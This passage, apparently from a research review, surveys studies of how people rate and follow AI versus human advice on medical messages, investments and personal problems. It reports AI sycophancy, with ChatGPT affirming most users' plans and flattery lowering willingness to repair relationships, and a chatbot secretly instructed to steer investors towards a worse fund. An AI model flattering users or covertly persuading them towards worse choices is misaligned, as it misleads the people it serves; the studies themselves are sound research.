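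In the first experiment, people who saw the AI label rated the answers 0.28 standard deviations less reliable and 0.27 less empathetic than people who saw the physician label. These are small effects. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the physician-label group would rate reliability higher than a randomly chosen person from the AI-label group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. The second experiment, with a sample that matched the UK population on age, gender and ethnicity, found the same pattern, and people were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought an AI had been involved. The label did not change how easy people found the answers to understand in either experiment, so people did not rate the AI lower on every measure.

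At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. Similar shares did so in the AI group (18.5%) and the physician group (19.3%). Saving a link is very different from following medical advice, and some people may only have been curious. Still, a lower opinion of the AI's answers didn't noticeably discourage people from trying it.

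The Duke experiment can fairly be summarised as "patients prefer AI messages" and this one as "patients are biased against AI advice", because they tested different things. Reis and colleagues deliberately varied only the label, so differences in the writing could not affect the ratings. Cavalier and colleagues varied the text as well, and the 0.30-point preference for AI messages in their study comes from the writing. They also found that naming an AI lowered ratings by 0.13 points, which is consistent with the small label effect that Reis and colleagues found.

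Two years later, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026) still found a label effect. People judged advice slightly more credible and slightly more worth following when the label named a licensed nurse than when it named either of two AI sources. Participants who were more sceptical of medicine thought the AI nurse more competent and the human nurse less competent than other participants did.

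### Doctors who use AI

A doctor will often check or edit an AI draft before sending it, so an honest label would mention both. But Reis and colleagues found that people rated the answers no more reliable or empathetic when the label named a physician and an AI than when it named the AI alone.

Even AI that has nothing to do with the advice can affect a doctor's reputation. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a physician lower for competence, trustworthiness and empathy if the description mentioned any use of AI. Their willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 points when the description didn't mention AI, 3.32 when it mentioned AI for administration and 3.15 when it mentioned AI for treatment. These drops are larger than the one the AI label caused at Duke, perhaps because participants had no helpful reply to weigh against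 the mention of AI.

Other studies of doctors who use AI have found smaller effects or none. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (2026), the odds that participants would expect to follow a recommendation were 16% lower if the doctor had used AI than if the doctor had used another form of support, and the margin of error only just excludes no difference. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026) describes earlier experiments as inconsistent, with some finding that people trust a doctor who uses AI as much as a doctor working alone.

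### Physicians as the audience

In Brooks, Blankson and colleagues' *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (2026), 52 physicians compared GPT-4's answers to patients with other physicians' answers. When they were not told the source, they ranked GPT-4's answers higher in 78% of comparisons, almost the same share as in Ayers and colleagues' study.

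*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, the physicians who teach at medical schools. The study tested consultation advice, which a physician normally gets from a specialist about a particular patient. The physicians rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and they adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed the advice had come from. The adoption rates matter more for patients than the ratings do, because they reflect physicians' willingness to follow the advice as well as their opinion of it.

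Ignoring the source is sensible if the advice is equally good, but physicians also need to notice when advice is wrong. Gaube and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested this before chatbots were in common use by giving physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was attributed to AI. Physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who had less expertise in reading X-rays, did not rate it lower.

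The radiologists thought less of the advice when it was labelled as AI, but inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses worse whichever source the researchers named. The same gap between people's opinion of advice and its effect on their decisions appeared when ChatGPT advised people on trolley problems. The internists' indifference to the source in the 2026 report is less surprising given that doctors in their specialty had shown no aversion to an AI label five years earlier.

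Physicians seem less comfortable with colleagues who use AI. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025) surveyed clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals in August and September 2024. Medical Economics (2025) reports that the 276 participants gave physicians lower ratings for clinical skill and overall competence if they appeared to rely on generative AI for a treatment decision. Ratings fell less, but still fell, if the physician used AI only to check a decision. Doctors may therefore have a reason not to mention their use of AI, apart from any worry about patients.

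### Whether a clinic should tell its patients

Cavalier and colleagues describe three options for a clinic that uses AI to draft its messages. It can say nothing about the AI, because patients are slightly more satisfied that way, it can tell every patient, or it can let each patient decide whether to be told. The researchers consider the last option ethically reasonable but hard to put into practice.

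They favour telling all patients when AI is used. They argue that patients have a right to information relevant to their care, including the source of a message, and that clinicians already have more power than patients, an imbalance that hiding the use of AI would worsen. These reasons would still apply if disclosure lowered satisfaction by much more than 0.13 points. They also argue from the data that there is no practical barrier to disclosure, since satisfaction stayed high under the AI label. Finally, they cite the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which recommends telling people when an automated system is in use.

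They cite the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby for the opposing view. Blumenthal-Barby supports transparency in principle but questions how or why clinics should notify patients about AI. On this view, a bare notice means little to patients, a full account of the technical details, risks and benefits might overwhelm them, and they already trust their clinicians to make the right decisions.

This objection seems stronger for software that helps choose a treatment than for a message. A patient might need to know how often the software is wrong, and for whom, to make use of a notice about it. Patients don't need technical knowledge to care whether their own doctor wrote a message telling them not to worry.

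Leaving AI replies unlabelled may also mislead patients about who wrote them, which satisfaction scores don't measure. Participants at Duke were about as satisfied with unlabelled replies as with those labelled human, and Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human author unless told otherwise, though they didn't ask participants what they had assumed. If that is right, a clinic that doesn't label its AI replies keeps its extra 0.09 points of satisfaction by leaving patients with a false belief. Such a small difference is a weak reason to do that, especially when patients would probably still prefer the labelled AI reply to the one it replaced.

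Where the law requires a notice, the clinic can choose only the wording. Cavalier and colleagues asked participants to rank five possible notices, and 893 replied. The most popular, which 33% put first, was also the shortest: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Duke is adopting it. The wording is fair if Dr. T. has substantially rewritten a draft. For replies like those in the experiment, which GPT-3.5 had written almost entirely, it would credit the doctor with the machine's work, and a patient could take "automated tools" to mean a spellchecker. The researchers measured how much a label naming AI as the author lowered ratings, so they don't know whether this gentler notice would lower them less. Reis and colleagues found that a label crediting both a physician and an AI lowered ratings as much as one crediting only an AI.

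## Financial advice and investment choices

Most participants in the medical studies judged advice meant for somebody else, so approving a bad answer had no consequences for them. In investment experiments, researchers can pay people according to how their choices turn out. This makes finance a good field for testing whether people who say they don't want an AI adviser also ignore its advice.

### Wanting a human adviser and following either one

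*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2024) reports two experiments in which people played an investment game with money at stake. In each round, participants decided how much to invest, received advice from a human or an AI adviser, and then chose a final amount. The first experiment had 138 participants and 32 rounds, and the second had 578 participants and 26 rounds.

The researchers also asked which kind of adviser people preferred, on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). According to Musso and Kappes's poster of the same title, the average in the first experiment was 56.78, a slight but statistically reliable preference for humans. Yet participants followed the two kinds of advice about equally. Their average weight on advice was 0.43, meaning they moved 43% of the way from their first amount to the recommended one. Himmelstein and Budescu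 described weights of 0.2 to 0.3 as common, so the similar results for the two advisers were not simply due to participants ignoring both. The second experiment produced the same results.

However, an average of 56.78 is close to indifference, and people who only slightly prefer a human have little reason to treat an AI's advice differently. Participants with strong preferences did take more of the advice from their preferred source, whether human or AI. The poster's conclusion that preferences "barely matter" fits the average participant better than it fits those with strong preferences.

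*Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from November 2026, describes a fuller version of the research in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. This version covers three experiments with more than 1,250 people, and may include the two from 2024. Most participants said beforehand that they would rather take financial advice from a human. The researchers then assigned each person an adviser at random, and in all three experiments the AI's advice changed people's investments about as much as the human's. The report doesn't give the weights on advice, so the earlier figure of 0.43 is only a guide to how far people moved.

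One of the three experiments also measured trust. People who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but they were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations. This need not contradict the earlier finding about strong preferences, because a preference compares two advisers, and someone who distrusts AI may also have little faith in a human stranger's investment tips. The researchers suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons largely unrelated to a particular piece of advice. For example, a person who worries about AI taking jobs may still think its suggested investment is sensible.

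The advice in this game was an amount of money, so the AI could not gain influence by writing well. People followed both advisers to a similar extent. The researchers did not test whether the advice was profitable, so the experiments do not show whether people were right to follow it.

### Two index funds, one always worse

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a choice with a right answer. Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They first decided how much to put into an index fund every period, with a minimum of 15, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index but charged different fees:

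- Provider A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value.
- Provider B took 6 units from each purchase and 3% of the final value.

What an investor ends up with depends on three things:

final value = (amount per period − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × market growth

Market growth is the same for both providers, so only the fees matter. For someone who invests 45 units per period, Provider A gives 43 × 0.91 = 39.13 before growth, and Provider B gives 39 × 0.97 = 37.83. For someone who invests all 100, the figures are 89.18 for A and 91.18 for B. The two providers give the same amount at about 66.7 units. Whatever the market does, A leaves the investor with more below that amount and B does above it. Economists call the worse option "dominated", because no attitude to risk could justify choosing it.

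Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Other investors had to discuss the choice with an adviser, whom they could send up to ten messages. The researchers decided at random which fund each adviser would promote, so about half of the advice was misleading. There were three main kinds of adviser:

- **A neutral chatbot.** This was based on GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model. Investors did not know that it had instructions to favour one fund.
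- **A bank's chatbot.** This was the same chatbot, presented as a service from the investor's bank. Another participant played the bank and received £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not how large it was or which fund would earn it.
- **A human.** Another participant gave the advice and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors knew as much about this bonus as they did about the bank's.

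| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Human | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The human advisers also changed people's choices in both directions, but significantly less than the bank's chatbot did.

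Investors' own judgment gave them some protection against misleading advice. Without advice, about 36 of every 100 people would have chosen the wrong fund. The neutral chatbot's good advice corrected at least 24 of those 36, or about two-thirds. Its misleading advice changed the minds of at least 29 of the 64 who would have chosen correctly, or a little under half, and those 29 clearly over-relied on it.

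Greubel and colleagues had expected investors to be more sceptical of the bank's chatbot, but the differences between the two chatbots could easily have been due to chance. Investors learned from the disclosure that the bank had an interest, but not which fund it wanted to sell, so they couldn't tell whether to discount the recommendation. The result therefore doesn't show that a more specific warning would fail.

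The choice of fund also made little difference to what participants earned. Given the fees and the odds of the index rising, the wrong fund would cost someone who invested 45 units per period about 4 pence on average, and someone who invested all 100 about 6 pence. Participants earned £4.46 on average for the whole study. People choosing a pension fund have far more reason to check the arithmetic or ask someone else, so the chatbot might influence them less.

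The researchers ran the treatments on different days, so they did not assign participants to a chatbot or a human purely at random. The groups differed somewhat in their characteristics, but adjusting for this hardly changed the results.

### Why the chatbot had more influence

The human advisers were ordinary participants, and professionals might have been more persuasive. In a smaller, exploratory part of the study, 200 investors talked to people who said they worked as financial advisers. These advisers influenced investors more than the ordinary participants had, but less than the chatbot.

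In the transcripts, the chatbot and the human advisers exchanged similar numbers of messages with investors, used similar arguments, such as references to the fees, and made clear recommendations about equally often. The chatbot's messages were longer and more analytical, but such features explained little of its advantage.

Greubel and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini score each conversation for persuasiveness. The chatbot's conversations scored much higher, and the scores accounted for a considerable share of the difference in influence. But GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's messages, and it may give higher scores to writing like its own. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the chatbot was more influential because its arguments were better.

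Misleading advice also affected people who seemed knowledgeable. According to a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), more than 87% of those who invested larger amounts chose the better fund without advice, but fewer than 50% did so after a misleading AI recommendation. This group had higher financial literacy on average. However, the better fund for large investments also had the lower percentage fee, so some of these investors may have chosen it only because they compared percentages. A chatbot could easily make them doubt that choice by pointing to the other fee.

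### ChatGPT's advice and real portfolios

The bonus may have made investors in that experiment more suspicious of the human advisers. But Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, also found an advantage for AI in three incentivised experiments. According to Greubel and colleagues, participants were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. This goes further than Musso and Kappes's result, in which the two kinds of adviser had about equal influence.

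Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied people investing their own savings through an American wealth management platform, which introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in November 2024. The data link customers' conversations with the assistant to their later trades. After customers began using the assistant, their investment in index funds relative to individual stocks rose by 7.6 percentage points.

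Buying index funds spreads money over many companies, which reduces risk without necessarily reducing the expected return. Baldinger measured the benefit using "return loss", the expected return that investors give up at a given level of risk because they hold too few different assets. Return loss fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among customers whose portfolios had been the least diversified.

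Baldinger compares changes over time between customers who started using the assistant at different dates. This can remove the effect of lasting differences between customers, but customers chose when to start, and some may have done so because they were already planning to reorganise their investments. The study is good evidence that people act on AI advice when much more than a few pence is at stake, but because no group received the same advice from a human, it can't show whether they would have followed a person more or less.

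### Advice in the style of an AI, an expert or a peer

Some comparisons favour AI, but in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) found that readers preferred advice that sounded like a financial planner to advice that sounded like an AI. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) reports further results from the same experiment on 285 American adults, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

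The researchers told GPT-5.3 Instant, an OpenAI model, to act as a "neutral AI financial assistant" and answer eight personal finance questions on topics such as credit card debt, travel insurance and emergency savings. They then wrote two more versions of each answer by hand, keeping the facts, numbers, main reasoning and recommendation the same. No financial planner wrote the expert-style advice, but a model may have helped with the drafts, because one of the papers mentions "prompting instructions" for constructing the versions.

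The versions differed in how they presented the advice:

- The AI style was impersonal and analytical, with a lot of "if this, then that" reasoning.
- The expert style was professional and measured, and connected the decision to financial principles and long-term plans.
- The peer style was informal and drew on personal experience, like a post in an online forum.

Each reader rated four answers on ten qualities, then ranked all three versions of an answer to a new question. Of the 92 readers who saw no source labels, 47.8% ranked the expert style first, 31.5% the peer style and 20.7% the AI style. They also rated the expert style above the AI style on eight of the ten qualities. The largest difference, 0.60 standard deviations, was in how well the advice fitted the person's situation. Differences in trust and willingness to follow the advice were about half as large.

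Unfamiliarity with AI is unlikely to explain this, since two-thirds of the sample had used AI for their personal finances at least once. Readers seem to have objected to the wording. Warren and colleagues argued that style gave GPT-4 its lead over students in the moral study, but here AI-style text did worse even though the recommendation was the same.

The result is weaker evidence on whether people prefer human advice to AI advice. The expert versions were rewrites of an AI's answers, and a careful rewrite may improve a text whatever style it aims for. The researchers also excluded personal anecdotes and emotional reassurance from the AI style, although chatbots do offer reassurance. A model can also imitate a professional, as GPT-4 did when it copied Appiah's style.

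Other readers saw labels, some of them false. Truthfully labelling the AI-style answers as AI did not reliably lower their ratings on any measure, and it raised their rating for fitting the situation by 0.40 standard deviations. Falsely labelling them as a certified financial planner's work raised their ratings for fit and overall quality by 0.47 standard deviations each, compared with no label. The higher quality rating may reflect favouritism towards experts, but the higher fit rating is harder to interpret because the AI label raised it nearly as much.

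Readers also made no financial decisions. They said how comfortable they would feel following the advice in someone else's position, so their answers show their preferences, not whether they would actually follow the advice.

### When a human and an AI advise together

Many customers of banks and investment firms will get advice from a person who uses AI. Stradi and Verdickt (2024) tested how people respond to this by showing 3,600 participants in the US forecasts for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The forecasts came from human analysts, AI systems or a combination of the two (University of Auckland, *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?*, 2024).

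*Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (Verdickt, 2024) concludes that investors prefer human expertise for financial forecasts. Participants adjusted their own expectations less when the analyst had used AI. Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more to AI forecasts than others did. The researchers also replaced "AI" with "ChatGPT" to see whether a familiar name would help. In a press release published by Scoop, Verdickt says it did not, and that investors may have distrusted ChatGPT even more than an unnamed AI model.

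An experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks seems to point the other way. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer, Li and Hinz compared investment advice from an AI alone with AI advice that reached customers through a human banker. Customers were more willing to follow the advice when a banker was involved. In a press release, HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work, attributes this to greater "decision comfort" and adds that the bankers did not necessarily make the advice worse.

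The two studies are compatible because they used different baselines. Stradi and Verdickt found that people responded less to a human's forecast when AI was added, while Yang and colleagues found that people responded more to an AI's advice when a human was added. Both results would follow if people gave most weight to a human alone, less to a human with AI, and least to AI alone.

This order didn't hold in Reis and colleagues' medical experiments, where people rated advice from a physician and an AI together no higher than advice from an AI alone. A customer may see a banker as someone who knows their circumstances and is accountable for the recommendation, whereas participants in the medical experiments saw only a stranger's answer with a label on it. Those experiments were also online, so participants had nobody to talk to.

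If a banker makes customers more likely to follow AI advice without improving it, the customers benefit only when the advice is good. This matters in Europe, where data protection and AI laws promote or require human involvement in some automated decisions. That involvement would protect customers if the banker caught errors, but it could make a bad recommendation more persuasive if the banker only passed it on.

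### Ratings, stated preferences and paid choices

People in these studies tend to choose a human adviser when given the choice. In *Robo-investment aversion*, published in 2020, before ChatGPT, participants preferred a human's stock advice to a computer's in 57.3% of cases. The researchers had told them that humans and computers performed about equally well overall. The preference was almost the same for stocks in controversial industries (57.0%) as for other stocks (57.6%).

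A preference for human advisers can affect which adviser people go to without affecting how closely they follow the advice they get. Musso and Kappes assigned advisers at random, so participants who wanted a human could not turn the AI down. Outside an experiment, many of them might never have consulted an AI. According to a 2026 Gallup survey that Kapadia and colleagues cite, 32% of American adults who had looked for financial guidance in the previous year consulted a professional, and 18% used AI tools. These figures reflect cost and habit as well as preference.

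When people choose an adviser, they make a different decision from when they judge whether a recommendation is better than their own first idea. Musso and Kappes found that different psychological factors predicted which adviser people preferred and how far they followed the AI's advice. Participants' stated intention to take advice from a source predicted their behaviour better than their preference between sources. A bank that wants to know whether its customers will follow a chatbot would therefore learn more by asking whether they intend to take its advice than by asking whether they prefer it to a banker.

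Ratings depend on the text as well as the source, and they can favour either human or AI advice. In Kapadia and colleagues' study, readers gave lower ratings to advice written in an AI style and said they would be less comfortable following it. It is uncertain whether they would actually have followed it less. They answered both questions about the same text within moments of each other, which tends to make the answers agree.

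Paying participants doesn't fully explain why AI did better in some experiments than in others. The savings bank experiment involved real customers, and AI advice was less persuasive there without a banker. The experiments also differed in what the adviser could do. An AI that only gave an amount to invest had about as much influence as a human, while a chatbot that could argue for its advice and answer questions had more influence than a human who could do the same. No experiment has varied both the payment and the form of the advice, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

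Young investors may not share the general preference for humans. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports on a survey by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it. In the survey, 56% trusted AI tools and 47% trusted television and radio. Although 73% recognised that AI can give inaccurate information, 38% were happy to make an investment decision based only on what an AI told them. The published comparison covers media sources and influencers, so it doesn't show whether these investors would choose AI over a financial adviser.

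These studies mostly did not test whether people could tell AI advice from human advice. Musso and Kappes and Greubel and colleagues told participants whether their adviser was human or AI. Kapadia and colleagues asked three annotators to sort the texts by style. The annotators were right 91.7% of the time, but they knew which three styles to look for and were not the readers who ranked the advice.

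## Personal advice in online replies and live conversations

Researchers evaluate personal advice by what people think of it and what they do afterwards. They can check an investment choice against the fees, but they usually have no comparable check for advice about someone's habits, career or generosity.

### Replies to people who want more self-discipline

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they collected the top-rated comment and a second comment that scored higher than about 90% of the others. They then had GPT-4o and GPT-5 each write a reply.

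The raters were 161 people who worked as teachers, HR staff, coaches, counsellors or in similar jobs. The researchers call them experts but concede that they may not be. Each rater read two posts with all four replies, without knowing that AI was involved. They scored every reply on six statements, then ranked the four by overall effectiveness and again by likely benefit over the next few months. The researchers then showed them the replies again and asked them to tick any they thought an AI had written.

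One post came from a 31-year-old man who was physically fit and had some savings, but had no job and few friends. The top Reddit comment told him in one sentence to become a fitness instructor. GPT-4o praised him for reaching out and listed five steps, from setting small goals to seeing a therapist. The researchers had told it to write like a typical Reddit commenter and avoid bullet points, but it used a numbered list with bold headings, which few forum comments do.

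Raters ranked both models' replies clearly above both human comments. The models' lead grew when raters thought about long-term benefit, so the raters don't seem to have chosen replies only for the comfort they would give the poster at the time.

The same raters marked about one in five human comments as AI-written, but far more of the models' replies. They recognised GPT-4o more often than GPT-5, although they rated GPT-4o slightly higher on most qualities. The paper shows the exact preference and detection rates for each source only in a bar chart.

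The paper does report scores from a smaller check on 20 posts from November 2025, which were too recent to be in GPT-4o's training data. Three of the paper's authors rated the replies to these posts from 1 to 7.

| Statement about the reply | Top Reddit comment | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to be effective | 4.73 | 5.98 |
| Clear and thorough | 4.62 | 6.35 |
| Supportive and respectful | 5.03 | 6.57 |
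| Tailored to the person | 5.00 | 5.92 |
| Would seek advice from this source again | 4.67 | 6.33 |
| More focused on pleasing than on objective guidance | 3.45 | 5.03 |

These raters knew the project well and could probably guess which replies were GPT-4o's, so the table is weak evidence by itself. But it matches the pattern in the main study, including in the last row, where a high score is a criticism.

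Kumar and colleagues remark that being easy to detect did not reduce the preference for AI advice. Their results support this only on average. Raters ticked the models' replies as AI more often and also ranked them higher, but the paper doesn't report how each rater ranked the replies he or she ticked. People who suspected a GPT-4o reply may have ranked it lower than people who didn't, as Garcia and colleagues' readers agreed less with the answers they suspected. Anyone could check this in the data that Kumar and colleagues have released, but the ticks record only what raters thought after they had finished ranking and someone had mentioned AI.

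In a second study, 49 new raters compared edited replies to 25 of the posts. GPT-5 had revised the top Reddit comment and GPT-4o's reply, either on its own or using suggestions from the first group of raters. The Reddit comment that GPT-5 had revised on its own did best on overall effectiveness. Raters marked it as AI less often than the versions based on GPT-4o's replies, which they marked about a quarter of the time. AI editing can therefore make a person's advice more popular without making it look especially machine-written.

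Much of that gain may come from length. GPT-5 had instructions to match the length of the original comments, which averaged 113 words, but its revisions averaged 317. The Reddit comments that it revised using the raters' suggestions averaged 120 words and came last in both rankings.

### A preference for an adviser that everyone knew was AI

In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, the researchers told people from the start whether their adviser was ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. The final sample was 572 people, about a quarter of them advisers. The rest decided how they would split the £97 lottery prize with the malaria charity if they won, and knew that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. The researchers randomly assigned them ChatGPT, a human adviser or no adviser, and those with an adviser named a provisional amount before the chat. ChatGPT and the human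 advisers received similar instructions, which described the decision but didn't ask them to argue for or against giving.

| Rating from 1 to 7 | ChatGPT | Human adviser | Gap in standard deviations (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 5.82 | 4.45 | 0.98 |
| Trustworthy | 5.64 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Agreed with and reassured me about my first plan | 5.68 | 4.81 | 0.63 |

This is the clearest evidence that people can know advice comes from an AI and still prefer it. Everyone who had chatted with ChatGPT correctly said afterwards that their adviser was an LLM, so none of its high ratings came from people who mistook it for a person. Participants also could not choose their adviser, so people who like AI could not opt for it. In the studies of legal and newspaper advice, by contrast, the AI's lead shrank or reversed once researchers named the sources.

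Only 64% of the people who chatted with a person believed they were doing so, and only 60% of the human advisers believed that they were advising a person. Some people may have given their human adviser lower ratings because they suspected a bot. But ChatGPT still led on trust and rationality among people who believed what they had been told, and also when the researchers counted only pairs in which both sides believed it. A lively, attentive adviser is probably easier to recognise as human, so if this restriction had any effect, it should have favoured the human advisers.

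However, the human advisers were a weak comparison. They wrote an average of 64.5 words per conversation, while ChatGPT wrote 525, although the chats between people lasted about a minute longer. ChatGPT more often gave facts about the charity, suggested a split and explained its reasoning. As an example of a low-effort adviser, the researchers describe one who replies "yes exactly" to "I don't know anything about this charity". The experiment shows that people prefer ChatGPT to a stranger with little to say. A friend or someone who knew about malaria charities might have done much better.

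Maier and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Babin and Chauhan in which participants in economic games also preferred human advice and behaved more generously after receiving it. In most earlier experiments of this kind, participants could not reply to the advice they received.

### Why the preferred adviser had no more influence

Donations averaged £25.8 with ChatGPT, £28.3 with a person and £30.4 with no adviser, differences that could all be due to chance. They therefore gave no clear sign that people deferred more to the adviser they trusted more. The data were about five times as likely if the two kinds of adviser had the same effect as if their effects differed. Participants said that ChatGPT had changed their minds slightly more than the human adviser had, but this difference was not reliable among people who believed their human adviser was human.

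The researchers attribute this result to the similarity of the advice. When ChatGPT suggested an amount, the average was £36.7, compared with £35.9 for the human advisers. This is surprising, because ChatGPT gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials when the researchers asked it to make the decision itself. In conversation, it seems to have adapted to what the user had in mind. The human advisers came from the same population as the people they advised, so they probably had similar ideas about a reasonable donation.

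This explanation also limits what the result can show about deference. If two advisers recommend the same amount, people who follow one of them more closely will not end up far from people who follow the other. Suppose everyone plans to give £26, and moves a quarter of the way towards £36 if the adviser suggests it. ChatGPT named an amount in 63.9% of conversations and human advisers in 33.3%, so average donations would rise by:

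- ChatGPT: 0.639 × 0.25 × £10 = £1.60
- Human adviser: 0.333 × 0.25 × £10 = £0.83

If people instead gave ChatGPT's suggestions twice as much weight, its figure would be £3.20, and the gap between the groups would be only £2.37. The margin of error on that gap is more than £5 either way. Adjusting for the amounts people first named makes the comparison more precise, but probably not enough to detect such a difference. The experiment therefore gives no sign that people deferred more to ChatGPT, and it makes a large effect on donations unlikely, but people could have given ChatGPT's suggestions somewhat more weight without the researchers detecting it.

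### Flattery and high ratings

Language models tend to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Maier and colleagues used a language model to sort the transcripts by how the adviser had responded to the person's plan. ChatGPT affirmed the plan in 87% of conversations and human advisers did so in 47%. Outright challenges were rare, at 0% for ChatGPT and 3% for human advisers.

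The 87% is less bad than it sounds, because merely building on a plan counts as affirming it. ChatGPT also wrote eight times as much as the human advisers, which gave it more chances to say something encouraging. Still, participants noticed the difference themselves, as the last row of the ratings table shows.

Agreement seems to have helped both ChatGPT and human advisers. People who felt that their adviser agreed with them trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.22 for ChatGPT and 0.38 for humans, and found it less manipulative. But these correlations are too weak for flattery to be the main reason for ChatGPT's lead in trust. Even if agreement caused all of the extra trust that went with it, ChatGPT's advantage of 0.63 standard deviations in perceived agreement would add only 0.14 (0.63 × 0.22) to 0.24 (0.63 × 0.38) standard deviations of trust. That is between about a sixth and a quarter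 of the actual lead of 0.92. This estimate is rough, and flattery that people didn't recognise as agreement could add to it. The facts and reasons in ChatGPT's longer messages probably mattered more, but no one has yet repeated the experiment with advisers who write equal amounts.

Better evidence that flattery causes higher ratings comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In one of its experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict with someone and read an AI's reply, which either took their side or did not. These are the approximate averages from the study's statistical model:

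| Response | Without flattery | With flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Trust in its morals | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Wish to use it again | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Belief that they were in the right | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 5.1 | 3.8 |

Flattery changed what people intended to do even more than it changed their opinion of the AI, compared with an AI that did not take their side. The donation experiment, where a flattering adviser made no measurable difference, mostly lacked this contrast because hardly any adviser of either kind pushed back. Someone who plans to give £20 and hears that this is generous will probably give £20. The first amount people named accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave. Agreeing with people may therefore partly explain both why ChatGPT was popular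 and why it had so little effect.

How much more AI flatters than people do depends on which people it is compared with. Maier and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons that took their human replies mostly from Reddit, where users expect an argument. The same objection applies to the study by Kumar and colleagues, whose raters found the models' replies more sycophantic than those of commenters on a forum about self-discipline.

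### Following advice after the conversation

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, seem to have found far more influence. They asked 2,302 UK adults to choose a topic from health, careers and relationships. Most then discussed a problem of their own with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Everyone knew they were talking to an LLM, and the researchers told them to treat its advice with caution. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

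These figures aren't directly comparable with the donations. Participants reported their own behaviour, and someone who had followed only one of several suggestions could presumably say yes. They also brought their own problems and steered the conversation, so some of the advice may have matched what they already planned to do. The donation experiment shows how an adviser can agree with people without changing what they do. But people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that GPT-4o did more than repeat their plans.

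The researchers report no evidence of algorithm aversion, but their study couldn't have shown much about it because nobody received advice from a person. The 75.6% rate of following the AI's advice would look like aversion if 85% of people would have followed a friend's or counsellor's advice on the same problems, and like appreciation if only 60% would have.

People followed advice about serious matters nearly as often as advice about small ones. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it, and the rate did not fall reliably as the advice became more consequential or harder to reverse. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people fail to adjust their reliance on AI to the risk. They also found very little bad advice for people to reject. About 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter replaced those before anyone saw them. *Tailored to you*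 (2026), a later study of personalised chatbots, cites this result alongside evidence that people seldom adopt moral advice from an AI when its reasons are bad.

The role of flattery was less clear here than in the ratings. GPT-4o's overall sycophancy did not reliably predict whether people followed its advice, but in an unplanned analysis that split this measure into parts, people followed advice more often after conversations that contained more flattery. The experiment could properly test the effect of personal information because it randomly assigned whether GPT-4o had access to details about the participant. The effect was small, with 77.7% following the advice when GPT-4o had these details and 73.6% when it did not.

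Following the advice did not make people better off than the hobby group. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of mood and well-being, and by the follow-up the two groups were level. Those who followed GPT-4o's advice reported more improvement than those who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Acting on almost any suggestion may help people, or those who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Some advice, such as a suggestion to retrain or look for another job, may also take longer than two or three weeks to help.

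## What the cases share and where they differ

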